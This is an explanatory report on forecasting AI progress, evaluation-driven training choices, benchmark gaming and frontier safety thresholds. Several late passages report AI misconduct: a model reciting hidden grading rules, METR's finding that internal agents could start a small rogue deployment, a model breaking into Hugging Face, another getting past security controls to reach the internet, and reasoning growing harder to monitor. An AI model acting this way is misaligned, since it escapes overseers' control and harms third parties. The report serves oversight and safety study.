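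Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. It describes the path its authors thought most likely, but their median dates were later, so they expected reality to lag the scenario somewhat. Its most dramatic events come late in the story, so a good match on benchmarks and revenue so far doesn't test them.

### Where the errors came from

Forecasters also underestimated AI progress before LEAP. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a tournament, and 38 of its questions had answers by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, and superforecasters were further off, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

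Todd attributes many of the slow forecasts from early 2025 to averaging. Progress had sped up in 2024, nobody knew whether that would last, and Todd's numbers often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Halfway is a reasonable median for someone who thinks the two trends are equally likely, but the result will probably be near one of them, so the range has to include both. Cotra's range for the end of 2026, 15 to 40 hours, included both. Starting from the January record, a seven-month doubling time leads to about 17 hours by then, and a 131-day doubling time leads to about 39.

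Todd also admits to treating every percentage point gained as equal. In log-odds, going from 2 to 4 percent is a gain of 0.71, from 10 to 20 percent is 0.81, and from 10 to 12 percent is only 0.20. A model that has just gone from 2 to 4 percent may therefore be close to much larger gains. But forecasts made in log-odds can overshoot when the early scores are near zero. A log-odds line through FrontierMath's 1 and 19 percent gives 77 percent for January 2026, almost twice the actual score, because the 1 percent came from only a few solved problems. Fitting the line to scores above about 10 percent is safer.

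Outdated starting figures also caused errors, as with revenue in 2025. LEAP told its panelists that people used generative AI in about 2 percent of US work hours, but the study behind that figure later put it at about 4 percent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

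The forecast about open problems was wrong partly because of how Todd interpreted test scores. He had expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and finding something new. In mathematics the gap was small, and FrontierMath scores were a better warning than most people thought. This may not be true outside mathematics. A proof is easy to check, whereas organising the wedding in Cotra's list depends on vendors, guests and months of small judgements.

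### Forecasts that were right or too high

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd, who had expected the same, says they were right. People who underestimated progress on benchmarks could therefore still be right about the economy, and those who foresaw fast technical progress couldn't safely infer fast economic change from it. At the end of 2025, AI was used for 5.7 percent of work tasks, slightly more than the typical forecast of 4 percent.

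Company leaders were the main group to expect too much. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) lists three of their claims about 2025: Elon Musk said chatbots would become smarter than humans, Sam Altman said autonomous AIs would join the workforce, and Dario Amodei said AI would write 90 percent of code. None had come true by mid-January 2026. Todd suggests reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months. This rule fits the recent past, but Todd derived it after seeing the results, so it has the same weakness as a backtest.

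### Can AI models forecast AI progress?

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on questions about 4,760 scientific advances, about a quarter of them in AI. On advances that came after a model's training data ended, the models answered 45 to 53 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly. Always answering "no" would have scored 57 percent. But GPT-5.4 was right 79 percent of the time when asked which of four technical approaches would succeed. It could recognise a promising method but was poor at judging whether the method would work by a given date.

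The models also predicted dates that were too late, by a median of 4 months for the best model and 26 for the worst. Part of this error comes from the test's design. Every advance in it had happened by March 2026, so a prediction could be years too late but only slightly too early. A question about the future avoids this problem. In April 2026, when the best score on a version of OSWorld was 79.6 percent, the team asked models when it would reach 83 percent. It did so in May, earlier than every model had predicted. This is only one question, but most human forecasting errors are in the same direction.

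The models predicted the timing of advances more accurately in AI than in biology, chemistry, physics or medicine. Given the same evidence about 100 AI advances, people answered 73 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5 percent for GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and some participants may have half-remembered the results, although they were supposed to skip advances they recognised.

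AI does better on general questions about the world. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds that several systems are now statistically level with superforecasters on that test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all come from one round in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that top human forecasters were still ahead of individual AI systems in live contests on the forecasting site Metaculus in May 2026. Anyone who wants to use a model to forecast AI progress should first test it on a set of open questions and check whether it beats a trend line once the answers are known.

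## Using evaluation results to choose how to train

Most of the forecasts so far predicted a number, such as a score or a date, but developers often only need to rank their options. Patel (2026), in *Forecasting How Good a Language Model Will Be*, describes building a language model as a long series of comparisons between training texts, post-training recipes and architectures. To choose between two data mixtures, a developer can train a small model on each, test both, and use the better mixture for the large run. Suppose the small models score 31 and 34 percent, and large models trained on the same mixtures would score 62 and 67. The small models' scores are poor estimates of the large models' scores, but they rank the mixtures correctly. An error that affects both candidates equally doesn't change their order, so the order is usually easier to predict than the scores.

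### Ranking 25 data recipes

Measuring how often tests on small models identify the best training data also requires training large models on the mixtures that did worse in those tests, which developers can rarely afford. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) did this in *DataDecide* for 25 data recipes, which were well-known collections of web text and variations on them, for example without computer code or with only the highest-quality tenth of the documents. For each recipe, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds per size. They ranked the resulting 1,050 models by their average score on ten multiple-choice tests.

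The measure of success was decision accuracy, the share of recipe pairs in which the better recipe for the small models is also the better one for the largest models. The 25 recipes form 300 pairs, and guessing would get half of them right. Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the better recipe in about 240 pairs, or 80 percent, with roughly 2 percent of the compute of the largest models. Decision accuracy counts a mistake between two nearly equal recipes as heavily as one between recipes with very different results, so it probably understates how useful the small models were.

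Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to each recipe, most of them versions of the two-step prediction of scores. For the same compute, none chose recipes better than ranking them at one small size. A scaling law could in principle do better because it can predict that one recipe will overtake another as models grow, but the fitted curves were apparently too imprecise for this to help.

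The results depended heavily on the test. ARC Easy gave consistent rankings with a hundred-thousandth of the largest models' compute, while BoolQ was barely better than guessing until the large runs were under way. Ranking small models by the probability they assigned to the correct answer also helped. With this measure, 0.01 percent of the compute was enough to rank more than 80 percent of pairs correctly on several tests. Two of these were programming tests, on which small models solve too few problems to be ranked by accuracy. For models closer to the target size, accuracy worked better.

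The largest models in this experiment were small by current standards, and all of them trained on 100 tokens per parameter. A developer working at a much larger scale would have to check which tests still rank recipes reliably.

### Signal and noise

A test can rank models only if their scores differ by more than chance. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, turned this into a measurement that a developer can make before relying on a test:

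signal = (highest score − lowest score)/average score

noise = standard deviation of one model's scores over its last checkpoints/their average

The signal is measured across a group of models trained with similar compute. Suppose their scores on one test range from 30 to 42 percent and average 36 percent, and a typical model's last checkpoints also average 36 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The signal-to-noise ratio is then 12/0.6, or 20. On another test, a range of 2 points and a standard deviation of 1 point would give a ratio of 2. Across the tests in the study, this ratio explained 63 percent of the variation in decision accuracy, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well.

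The noise also affects the choice of checkpoint. On ARC Challenge, the scores of a 1-billion-parameter model varied by up to 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints, so a developer who keeps the checkpoint with the best score is partly selecting for luck. Averaging the scores of several late checkpoints raised decision accuracy on the average of all 30 tests from 68.9 to 71.3 percent. Smoothing the scores also made it easier to tell partway through training which of two runs would finish ahead.

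Another remedy is to drop the noisiest parts of a test. Scores on just 16 of the subjects in MMLU ranked recipes 2.6 percentage points better than scores on the whole exam. This is useful for choosing data, but 16 subjects cover much less knowledge, so their average is a worse measure of what a model knows.

The largest gains came from replacing the usual score with the loss on the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. The table shows how often results from 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted the winner among 1-billion-parameter models.

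| Test | Usual score | Loss on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| MMLU | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| PIQA | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| Social IQa | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| GSM8K | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MATH | 51.0% | 90.0% |

The two mathematics results differ from those of Magnusson and colleagues, who found that a similar switch didn't help, because the two teams defined winning differently. Heineman and colleagues use the same measure for the small and large models, so the 90 percent for MATH refers to predicting which large model has the lower loss on correct answers. Magnusson and colleagues also got above 80 percent when they judged the large models by the probability of the right answer, but not by the number of problems solved. A developer who cares about solved problems shouldn't rely on the right-hand column for mathematics.

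### Comparing models on an expert's solution

Small models often can't solve a hard problem, but they may still be able to predict the tokens of an expert's solution. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* uses this to compare them. The researchers give a model a written solution and measure how well it predicts each token, for example by checking whether the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely. Some versions give more weight to rare tokens or to places where the model is uncertain. Combining ten such measures with eight weightings gives 80 proxy metrics. The method takes very little compute because the model doesn't have to generate any text.

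The team first ranked 18 reasoning models on difficult tests of mathematics, science and programming. They learned a combination of the metrics from four tests and used it to rank the models on two others. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for the models' loss on web text and 0.54 for a single proxy metric.

They also ranked the 25 DataDecide recipes using models with only 4 million parameters, which took about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. The best metric correctly predicted the better recipe in more than 85 percent of pairs, and ordinary testing needed roughly 10,000 times more compute to do as well. But they chose that metric from the 80 after seeing the results, so a developer with new data should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

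The metrics can help predict scores as well as rankings. Forecasts based on the metrics from the first 80,000 steps of one training run predicted accuracy at 1.4 million steps with an average error of 2.4 points, less than half the error of forecasts from loss or compute. However, one of those two other forecasts was closer on five of the ten tests. The researchers haven't tried the method on AI agents, whose work often has no single written solution to follow.

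### Choosing a design with tiny models

Comparing model designs is simpler than comparing training data because, as long as the data stay fixed, loss can stand in for capability. The developer can then choose the design that reaches a given loss with the least compute. Researchers had doubted that this works below about 100 million parameters, where scaling laws seemed unreliable. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues show that poor tuning caused this apparent unreliability.

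They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on models with up to 268 million. At each size, they trained models with many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and used the best results.

| Settings tried per size | Scaling law |
|---|---|
| 4 | not visible |
| 16 | too noisy to estimate |
| 64 | clear, but extrapolates poorly |
| 256 | accurate |

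Small models need this much searching because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. Four random tries would include a setting that good 28 percent of the time for the smaller model and 73 percent of the time for the larger one. A developer who tries four settings at every size will underestimate the small models and fit a curve with the wrong slope.

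Other choices mattered less. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training reduced the squared error of the predictions by 98 percent, but the law was still recognisable without it. Every definition of parameter count the team tried gave a reasonable law, though researchers have long argued about which parameters to include.

Hundreds of training runs are feasible at this scale. If data grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 1,024 models with 34 million or 65,536 models with 4 million.

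The team then used the method to decide where to put normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through a network to keep them in a steady range. The original transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, placed them after each block of computation (post-norm), and later designs placed them before it (pre-norm). Researchers took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm. Lourie and colleagues compared the two using models of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. They trained 128 pre-norm models at each size. For post-norm, they trained about 512 models at each of the two smaller sizes and 128 at the largest. The experiment used less compute than five training runs of a billion-parameter model.

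They began with four checks:

1. Was the search thorough enough? Near the optimum, the best losses from a random search should follow a known distribution. Pre-norm fitted it readily, while post-norm did so only among its very best runs.

2. Does tuning get easier as models grow? It clearly did for pre-norm and only slightly for post-norm, which suggests that good post-norm settings would also be hard to find in a large model.

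3. Does loss still track capability? On several easy tests, both designs followed the same curve from loss to accuracy.

4. Does a scaling law appear? The law fitted to the two smaller sizes predicted the largest very well for pre-norm and reasonably well for post-norm.

Pre-norm scaled better over the sizes tested. When each design's scaling law was fitted with its own loss floor, the curves predicted that post-norm would overtake it at larger sizes, but with a shared floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. At sizes far beyond the data, the predicted loss is almost entirely the floor, which is very hard to estimate from small models. When the team repeated a fit on independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes, the estimated floors varied wildly. They therefore advise developers not to choose a design because it has the lowest extrapolated loss, and to put more trust in comparisons near the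 sizes trained.

The researchers chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better where the curves were reliable. This is sensible, but they already knew which design the field had adopted. A fairer test would use the method on an open question and then train both designs at a large scale. The method also doesn't extend to choosing data, because the link between loss and capability doesn't hold when the data changes, so developers still need tests for that choice.

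### Training towards the test

Test results also influence what developers train on next. If a model keeps failing database tasks, they can write more of those tasks for training or search for training text that resembles the test. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes scoring documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, training a classifier to predict the scores, and keeping the top 10 percent of the text.

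Careful developers check their training data for questions copied from evaluations. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 training tasks for AI agents against 3,251 evaluation tasks for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. This can find copied tasks, but new tasks of the same type will pass, and training on them can still raise the evaluation score.

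The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. Goodhart's law, the popular version, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Suppose, with invented figures, that whenever models gained 10 points on a public coding test, they also gained 8 on a company's own tasks. A developer then trains on imitations of the public test and gains 20 points. Under the old relation, the gain on the company's tasks would be 16 points, but the true gain may be only 4. The forecast of useful work would then be wrong, even though a forecast of the public score could still be accurate because developers will probably keep training for it.

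Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much this kind of practice had distorted comparisons between models. They divided 56 pretrained models into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report adding question-and-answer material to pretraining. At equal compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. They then fine-tuned all the models on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to about half a point on both tests, which was not statistically significant.

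Memorised questions can't easily explain the newer models' original lead. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models did no better than older ones when the test compared the probabilities of full answers. When the researchers rewrote the same questions to ask for one of four listed options, as MMLU does, the newer models scored much higher than the older ones, apparently because their training had included that format.

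### Publishing only the best result

A developer can also raise its published score without improving any model, by testing many versions and reporting the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found this on the voting site Chatbot Arena, which let some companies test models privately and choose which results to publish. Meta tested 27 private versions in one month before releasing Llama 4.

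If 27 equally good models each have an Arena rating with a standard error of 10 points, and the errors are independent, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. Private testing also gives a company more of the site's questions and votes to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70 percent, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the site, but they disclosed this and described their own private tests. They want the site to publish every submitted score and limit private versions, perhaps to three at a time. Forecasts from Arena ratings, such as Apollo Research's, should allow for this inflation.

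The top score is likely to be too high even if every company submits one model, because the winner is usually both good and lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that luck inflated the leading score by more than 1 point on 7 of 14 benchmarks. On 12 of the 14, the data couldn't separate the leader from at least one other model. A trend line fitted to record scores uses only these winning scores. Constant inflation would shift the line without changing its slope, but a growing number of competing models would make it too steep.

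### The gap on altered tasks in 2026

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeats an experiment by Lo and Lo that measures how well scores carry over to unfamiliar tasks. Lo and Lo changed the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a software benchmark, and updated the tests to match.

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
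| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

The changes could have caused part of the drop by making the tasks harder, but added difficulty does not easily explain other evidence in the same paper. On Terminal-Bench, Kimi-K3.1-Pro sometimes stated grading rules that appeared only in the hidden tests. One task asked for a harmonisation in the style of Bach and gave no vocal ranges, yet the model listed all four ranges that the hidden test checked. An automatic judge found such rules in the model's normal work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi-K3. A search for copied task descriptions, like the one above, would miss leaked grading rules.

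### When practice is real progress

Training for a test can also make a model more useful. If people want software bugs fixed, a developer should train models to fix bugs, and their scores on a bug-fixing test ought to rise as a result. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, rather than as malpractice, but they want comparisons to account for it.

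Their method can also check where a new model's lead over an old one comes from. A forecaster can give both models the same generous amount of practice on the task, then test them. If the lead disappears, it came mostly from practice, while a lead that remains suggests a deeper improvement. A lead from practice is still real to a customer who uses the models as they are, but a forecaster needs to distinguish it from a deeper improvement because gains from learning a format don't continue.

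Outsiders often can't fine-tune a closed model, or they lack suitable practice data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) avoids the need for a separate training set by using reinforcement learning at test time. After this training, model rankings on two mathematics tests, which had disagreed, became much more similar. Zhang and colleagues propose using published results to check whether scores on one benchmark shift relative to scores on another after the first benchmark is released.

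The most direct way to check whether the skill transfers is to test the model on altered or new tasks. In the table above, Kimi's lead over DeepSeek shrinks from 8.0 to 5.5 points on the altered tasks. Most of the lead remains, so Kimi is probably better at programming, though 89 tasks are too few to measure the change precisely. A developer can run the same kind of check by keeping a private test that nobody uses to choose data, settings or checkpoints. If the public score rises by 10 points, a 9-point rise on the private test means the training worked, while a 2-point rise means most of the gain is specific to the public test.

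### AI models that choose the experiments

AI models are beginning to make these development choices themselves. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well they do it on eight unpublished problems, such as selecting pretraining data and fine-tuning a model. The model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, runs the experiments so that the tested model's programming skill doesn't affect its score. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip.

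The researchers recruited 24 human experts, assigned at least two to each problem, and used the best human attempt as the baseline. If the expert took 40 hours and a model reaches the expert's final score in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This comparison is demanding because it sets the model's average over six attempts against the best of several people.

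The best models' multipliers have doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores, relative to the expert's, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models' speed at reaching an expert's result has therefore improved much faster than their final scores. A forecaster who used only the first trend could predict that AI will find better solutions than people do much earlier than it actually will.

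Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the final submissions by originality. Most tuned a known method or combined several. None contained a newly invented component, but neither did the human submissions, so this result doesn't show that the models were less original than the experts. The models handled noise worse than the experts did. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed, so it could easily mistake random variation for improvement.

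A good researcher can also save compute by predicting a result instead of running the experiment. The team asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90 percent of the gap around October 2030.

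All these problems came with a clear score to aim for, which real research often lacks. On four of them, the researchers hid the scoring rule and gave the models no validation scores. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057, although with four problems neither drop was statistically significant. Both models built their own tests instead. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden dataset, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and the resulting scores often predicted the real ones poorly.

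## Setting safety thresholds before the next model exists

Developers try to decide in advance which test result on a current model will make them start preparing for a more capable one. Safeguards take weeks or months to build, and if a developer trains a dangerous model without adequate ones, thieves could steal the model or it could do harm during testing. The developer may not be able to undo that damage, whereas it can correct a poor data mixture in the next run.

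### From a dangerous capability to a trigger

The first step is to describe the dangerous capability in terms people can check. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, does this for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as crossed if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the fastest pace they kept up over three or more model generations without much help from AI. For this second test, automation must also be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and further acceleration must look likely.

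Even when a threshold is precise, it can be hard to tell whether it has been crossed. METR's plausible range for Anthropic's current pace is 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, which includes values above and below this threshold.

The next step is to choose a warning test, which should be easier than the dangerous task. For hacking, this could be a set of short exercises on copies of real software, each with one known flaw. If a model fails most of them, even with good elicitation, it is unlikely to break into a well-defended network on its own. A model that passes might be dangerous, so it should be tested more closely. Current models should already solve some of the exercises, so that the trend in scores is visible.

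Finally, the developer decides which result on the warning test will trigger action and how often to run the test. Shah and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind forecasts when models will reach its thresholds and uses those forecasts to decide when to prepare safeguards. They assume that capabilities won't jump suddenly while compute and research effort grow gradually, but they don't assume any limit on how much capabilities can grow in a month. This is a good reason to test after a set increase in compute as well as after a set time.

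### Working out the safety buffer

The safety buffer is the gap between the trigger and the level that the developer considers dangerous. It has to allow for growth until the safeguards are working, for better elicitation after the test, and for errors in the test itself:

trigger = danger level/(growth × elicitation × error), where growth = 2^((i + s)/d)

Here i is the time between tests, s is the time needed to install safeguards, and d is the doubling time, all in months. The other two factors are how much later elicitation might improve the result and how far the test might have underestimated it.

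Suppose a safety team thinks models will become dangerous when their time horizon on hacking tasks reaches 40 hours. The team tests every three months and assumes the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as in METR's latest trend. The horizon then grows by a factor of 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8, between tests. The other allowances in the table are invented.

| Allowance | Factor | Trigger once included |
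|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 40 hours |
| Growth in the three months between tests | 1.78 | 22.4 hours |
| Growth in the two months needed to install safeguards | 1.47 | 15.3 hours |
| Later gains from elicitation | 1.5 | 10.2 hours |
| Measurement error | 1.4 | 7.3 hours |

On this trend, models cross the final trigger almost nine months before they reach 40 hours. If the allowances for elicitation and measurement error prove unnecessary, the safeguards will be ready four to seven months early, depending on how soon after the crossing a model is tested.

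The trigger also depends on the doubling time and on how often the team tests. With the other allowances unchanged, it would be:

| Doubling time | Monthly tests | Tests every three months | Tests every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14.2 hours | 11.6 hours | 8.6 hours |
| 3.6 months | 10.7 hours | 7.3 hours | 4.1 hours |

Measurement error can matter more than any of these factors. The top of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times the central estimate. If the team used a factor of 5.5 instead of 1.4, its trigger would fall below two hours, and models would cross it about 16 months before they reached 40 hours. The team would then gain more from adding long tasks to its test than from testing every month.

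The calculation also assumes steady growth. If a new model has a horizon three times its predecessor's, it can use up most of the buffer at once, so the team should test partway through training as well as on schedule.

### What the frameworks require

The first versions of the companies' frameworks included explicit numbers for when to test. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer and for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better training methods. A model that just missed the trigger would have at most four times as much effective compute at the next test, leaving a factor of 1.5 in the buffer. OpenAI's first framework called for tests after a twofold increase. Google DeepMind aimed to test after a sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

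Later versions dropped these numbers, and Anthropic (2026) partly explains why in its public record of changes to the policy. A 2024 review found that the company had not designed its tests in one subject to establish the sixfold buffer, because it could not confidently predict the buffer. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

The review also found that one round of tests was three days late and that some tests lacked basic elicitation. Anthropic then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six so that testers wouldn't have to rush. Horizons grow 1.8-fold in six months if they double every seven months, but 3.2-fold if they double every 3.6 months. An interval that was reasonable in 2024 therefore needs a much larger buffer now.

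The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

| Framework | Looking ahead | When to test or report | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Counts an expected doubling in the pace of AI progress as well as an observed one | A public Risk Report every three to six months | No set size |
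| OpenAI | Sets measurable thresholds in advance for each kind of severe harm | For each new frontier model and each major change in how people can use one | Preset test scores that show a model may have reached a threshold |
| Google DeepMind | Uses forecasts to time its safeguards | Regularly | An alert threshold below the dangerous level |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies estimate when their models will reach each higher tier of risk | Lighter tests at points the company chooses, and usually a report every six months on its most capable models | A safety margin for later capability gains and weak elicitation |

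The EU Code is the most explicit about forecasting. Companies have to justify their estimated dates and can give them as ranges or probabilities, but they choose the size of the margin. Signing is voluntary, though it helps a company show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary that the Code calls for and also covers a California law.

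Anthropic's policy has changed the most. Anthropic used to promise safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other companies did. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also calls for a strong argument that a model is safe instead of specific test scores, because Anthropic can't yet say in advance which tests will show whether it is. This avoids relying on a bad test but makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company has changed its threshold.

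The timing rules now cover some models that the public can't use. If Anthropic decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. METR favours assessing a whole company periodically over assessing one model at its release. In its first such assessment, published in May 2026, METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without permission, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

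OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open new ones. Models with High capability need safeguards before release, while those with Critical capability also need them during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside comparison with the 2023 version, describes the newer text as clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, but criticizes it for including little about how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work.

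### Astra, August 2026

As models approach a threshold, developers find it harder to show that the models are still below it. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold.

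OpenAI faced a similar decision six months later. Over a few days in early August, its internal tests of Astra, an unreleased model, showed large advances in programming and hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could no longer rule out Critical capability. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level.

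OpenAI acted before it had a firm answer. It isolated the test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and protected the model's parameters more strongly. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new standard. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, with systems that read the model's reasoning and alert a security team to dangerous actions.

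After more testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded on 1 September that the model did meet the Critical threshold. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them. Its reasoning had also become substantially harder to monitor, which weakens one of the safeguards OpenAI introduced in August.

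OpenAI acted on a suspicion, so it had stronger controls in place 25 days before it confirmed the danger. But the evidence for that suspicion came from Astra itself, so OpenAI's caution allowed for measurement error but not for capability growth between models. A buffer large enough to cover a generation of growth would have triggered the same controls while Sol was still the strongest model.

Another OpenAI model shows what can happen without such a buffer. During testing, the unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because, by Pachocki's account, the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023.

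### Late warnings and false alarms

Whether to act on a suspicion depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. If F is the cost of a false alarm, L is the cost of a late warning, and p is the probability that the model is dangerous, acting is better when

p > F/(F + L).

If a late warning would do 50 times as much damage as a false alarm, a developer should act once the probability that the next model will have a dangerous capability exceeds about 2 percent. It is then sensible to act whenever the developer cannot rule out that capability, even though most such alarms may be false.

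False alarms still waste time and compute. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new token-by-token monitoring uses about 20 percent more compute. The company also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. If Astra had turned out to be harmless, these measures would have had little benefit. Staff could also learn to ignore the trigger after repeated false alarms.

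Anthropic argues that acting alone can make the world less safe. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company loses some of its ability to do safety research. In its policy, Anthropic therefore promises to delay development as needed when it clearly has the lead, but makes no such general promise when it doesn't. This argument is much stronger for long pauses than for monitoring or better security, which a company can introduce without falling far behind.

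Setting several triggers, with milder responses at the lower ones, can make false alarms less disruptive. In the worked example, the team could start extra monitoring at 7 hours, restrict access to the model at 15 hours, and, at 22 hours, stop training until the remaining safeguards work. If the monitoring adds 20 percent to compute and starts four to seven months too early, it wastes about as much compute as the monitored work uses in one month. Anthropic's policy mentions the possibility of adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger milder measures.

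### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

A developer can also gain time by delaying some uses of a new model, even without knowing exactly what level of capability is dangerous. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would, among other things, make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

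Anthropic will try a 14-day version. It has also delayed pretraining its next model until at least January to work on safety and security (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei said no security incident prompted the delay. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security controls and gained internet access.

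*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of these measures. The figures are medians from wide ranges.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

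The estimates for the longer wait are based on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days because other research continues, though the true figure may be slightly higher. That estimate leaves out any benefit from six weeks of work on security and alignment.

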